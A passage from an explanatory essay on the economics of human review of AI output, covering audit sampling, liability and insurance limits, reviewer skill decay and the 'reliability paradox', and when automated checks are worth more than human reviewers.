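of whatever target the firm chose. The step size controls how far the threshold moves each time. If it and the spot-check rate are both 0.05, the margin is one percentage point after 4,000 errors, but after 40 errors it is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. A system that gets one case in 1,000 wrong needs four million cases to make 4,000 errors. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when errors are rare, and propose a different measure for such systems.

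They also assume that reviewers correct every error in the work they check. If 10% of errors are in work that nobody reviews, and reviewers miss 40% of the rest, 46% of all errors get through.

Targeted checks can also miss whole categories of error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food assistance program. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to their target, and adding ordinary review raised that number to 27. The AI could not detect some kinds of error, so people could find them only by reviewing cases it had not flagged.

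### Samples with consequences

Auditing a sample of work can affect the work that isn't audited if people know that a bad result will have consequences for them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that outside auditors pick pieces of research at AI companies and question the staff responsible, who must explain the work without AI assistance. If nobody can explain it, the company would have to pause any release that depends on that work until someone understands it. An experiment they cite found that people check more carefully when they feel accountable for a decision.

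If a quarter of the company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for advanced AI that makes such a test a condition of further development, so the effect on companies is unknown. Staff who understand a project well can also still have missed a mistake in it.

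In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, Bouzoukas (2026) suggests a cheaper test, in which a regulator picks one recent decision influenced by AI and asks for records that an independent reviewer can follow from start to finish. One case is a very small sample. If a tenth of a firm's decisions lacked proper records, the regulator would find the problem in only one drill out of ten.

### Making mistakes more expensive

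Liability rules can raise L, the firm's loss from an uncaught error. In the earlier example, customers bore half the losses, so a $1.50 check saved the firm only $1.20. Under full liability, the same check would save it $2.40, enough to justify keeping the reviewer.

The firm's expected bill also depends on whether customers can prove it was at fault. In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer (2026) gives a rough estimate of a 50% chance of proof for legal research, which would halve the expected bill. Doubling the damages would offset this, but English and American courts may refuse to enforce agreed damages that are out of all proportion to the customer's interest. Better records of who checked what would make fault easier to prove.

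Contracts often limit L as well. Bauer cites a benchmark of 16,140 business-software agreements signed between June 2025 and June 2026. Of these, 99% capped liability at a multiple of the fees, and 96% of those caps equaled the fees. Under a cap equal to the fees, a customer who had paid $50,000 and lost $2 million could recover at most $50,000.

No rule can make a firm pay more than it has. Suppose one case in a billion leads to a $10 billion disaster, and a reviewer would catch 60% of the errors that cause these disasters. Each check costs $1.50 and prevents an average of $6 of harm. But a firm worth $500 million can lose no more than that, so each check saves it an average of only 30 cents. The firm drops the reviewer even if it is fully liable, and raising the damages makes no difference.

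Insurance could let the firm cover losses larger than its assets. If an insurer charged each firm according to its risk, keeping the reviewer would lower the premium by roughly the losses the reviewer prevents. In this example, the firm's assets and insurance would have to total at least $2.5 billion for the check to pay for itself. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance, because insurers would risk their own money on their assessments, while auditors chosen by the developer have a conflict of interest.

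So far insurers have been moving away from these risks. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reports that the organization that writes standard US policy forms introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI losses this year, and that the insurer Berkley introduced one it calls "absolute". A lawyer interviewed by Carrier Management (2026) says more and more insurers are asking state regulators to approve such exclusions. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) calls on the US government to help build a market for AI insurance.

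An insurance exclusion could strengthen a solvent firm's reason to check, since the firm then pays for its own mistakes. But it does nothing about disasters that would cost more than the firm is worth. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company's insurance had already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

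Insurers also lack the data to decide how large a discount to give for a human reviewer. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI barely appear. An insurer that can't tell a careful reviewer from a careless one will probably offer the same discount for both, which has the same weakness as a legal mandate for human review.

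### The reliability paradox

Paying reviewers can keep them in their jobs without keeping them good at finding errors. After clinics introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) during colonoscopies, the detection rate in procedures done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the decline, Bauer notes, and a correction to the study has been published.

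Bauer calculates how much practice would prevent such a decline, building on a model in Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*. Let h be the share of cases that people work on themselves. In this version they learn only when the AI fails, so their skill grows in proportion to φ × π × h, where φ is the rate of learning and π is the AI's failure rate. It fades in proportion to γ × (1 − h), where γ is the rate of forgetting. The two balance when

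h = γ / (φπ + γ)

As an AI becomes more reliable, people have to do more of the work themselves to stay able to correct it, a result Bauer calls the reliability paradox. He roughly estimates that they would have to handle 75% of cases themselves in software development and 92% in radiology.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking correct outputs. The table uses φ = 1 and γ = 0.5. In its last column, people learn half as much from checking a correct output as from dealing with a failure.

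| AI's failure rate | Share of cases, if only failures teach | Share of cases, if correct outputs teach half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 43% |
| 10% | 83% | 48% |
| 1% | 98% | 50% |

Bauer thinks people learn very little from correct outputs. He cites a study in which inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. But the study shows how easily bad suggestions mislead people. It doesn't measure how much they learn by checking good ones, which Bauer considers the most valuable thing for researchers to measure next.

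If the first column is right, preserving skill through ordinary work would undo most of the benefit of automation. A firm whose clerks had to enter 83% of invoices by hand would keep about a sixth of the savings, and at 98%, a fiftieth. Artificial practice could be cheaper. In the formula, planting enough errors to raise the failure rate from 1% to 10% would reduce the share of invoices that clerks must enter by hand from 98% to 83%.

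Singh and colleagues explain why firms may pay for less practice than they need. When an AI is nearly perfect, a firm has little reason to prepare for its failures, and a worker can take the skill to another employer. Competition for staff can lead firms to pay for more practice if workers choose jobs that build their skills. But firms then tend to invest in workers who are already skilled, while the weakest reviewers may need the practice most.

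### Paying for a reserve of skill

Better automated checks can weaken human reviewers even when the organization pays for every mistake. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organization whose staff work alongside an automated checker that sometimes fails. The better the checker, the fewer extra errors a skilled person catches while it is running, so the organization spends less on practice and training. Its staff are then less prepared when the checker fails. The table gives the share of errors detected in their simulation, in which the checker fails after working normally for a long time.

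| Automated checker | While it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organization already bears all the harm from its errors here, so stricter liability would not close the gap. Lower liability widens it. When the intermediate checker first fails, an organization that bears only 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

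A regulator or customer could instead require an organization to be able to catch a minimum share of errors when the checker is unavailable. Gan and Gan report costs from *Procuring AI Oversight*, a companion working paper by Li Gan. Requiring the organization to catch at least half of errors during any interruption adds nothing to its costs with the two weaker checkers, because the organization already keeps enough skill to do so. With the best checker, the requirement adds about 15%. The parameters are invented, so a real requirement could cost much more or less.

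A promise to retrain people after a failure is a poor substitute for maintaining their skill. If skill fades by 10% per period and training takes four periods to have an effect, reviewers have to start with 37% more skill than they need, or they will fall below the minimum before the training helps.

Some regulators already require practice. To keep an active license, a US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings every 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. These rules set a minimum amount of practice, but someone also has to measure its effect. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but three years later government auditors found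 that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

For people who review AI output, Gan and Gan suggest a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests on cases with known answers, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the standard. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to rotate reviewers and train them to recognize fatigue. These measures aim to maintain the detection rate directly, and the tests make it possible to pay for a measured rate instead of a number of reviewers.

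Governments could subsidize human review because part of its benefit goes to people outside the firm. Where customers bear half the losses, a subsidy of 30 cents a case would keep the reviewer and prevent $1.20 of harm to customers, but only if the reviewer caught 60% of errors. That is a reason to make payment depend on test results. A public body could also employ reviewers and send them to firms when automated checks fail, although the reviewers would need to keep up with each firm's systems.

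### When the money would do more elsewhere

A subsidy is harder to justify when the check costs more than all the harm it prevents, including harm to customers. At an error rate of 0.5% and a loss of $200 per error, a reviewer who costs $1.50 per case prevents 40 cents of losses for every dollar spent. Adding a five-cent machine check that catches only a tenth of the errors would prevent 10 cents of losses per case, or $2 for every dollar spent. The firm can't keep adding machine checks indefinitely, since further models would miss many of the same errors, but it should probably add this one before paying for the reviewer.

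In *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, Zanardelli (2025) argues that adding a person isn't always the cautious choice. In his simulations of complex tasks, people and machines together can produce the most value, but only when each improves the other's work. Otherwise the combination can do worse than either alone, because the firm pays for both and gains too little.

Gan and Gan's results also support spending on better machines in many cases. Over a long period that includes interruptions, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, even though its staff are much less skilled, while the one with the weakest checker misses 15.0%. If errors arrive at a steady rate, a rule that kept the weaker checker to preserve human skill would let more errors through.

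The ranking can reverse if errors cluster when the checker is down. If an attacker waited for an interruption after a long quiet period, the organization would miss 78.5% of errors if it normally used the best checker and 25% if it used the weakest. A software update that disabled the checker and introduced new faults at the same time would have the same effect.

Even then, building more human skill is only one possible response. The organization could keep a second automated checker that does not depend on the first, postpone decisions until the first one is working again, or suspend the service. It could also tell reviewers to be more suspicious. In the organization with the best checker, letting reviewers wrongly flag 20% of good outputs instead of 5% raises detection from 21.5% to 50.6% without more training. For a bank that can hold payments for a day, a few hours of delay may be cheaper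 than years of practice. A hospital or power plant often can't wait, so it has more reason to pay for people who can check unaided.
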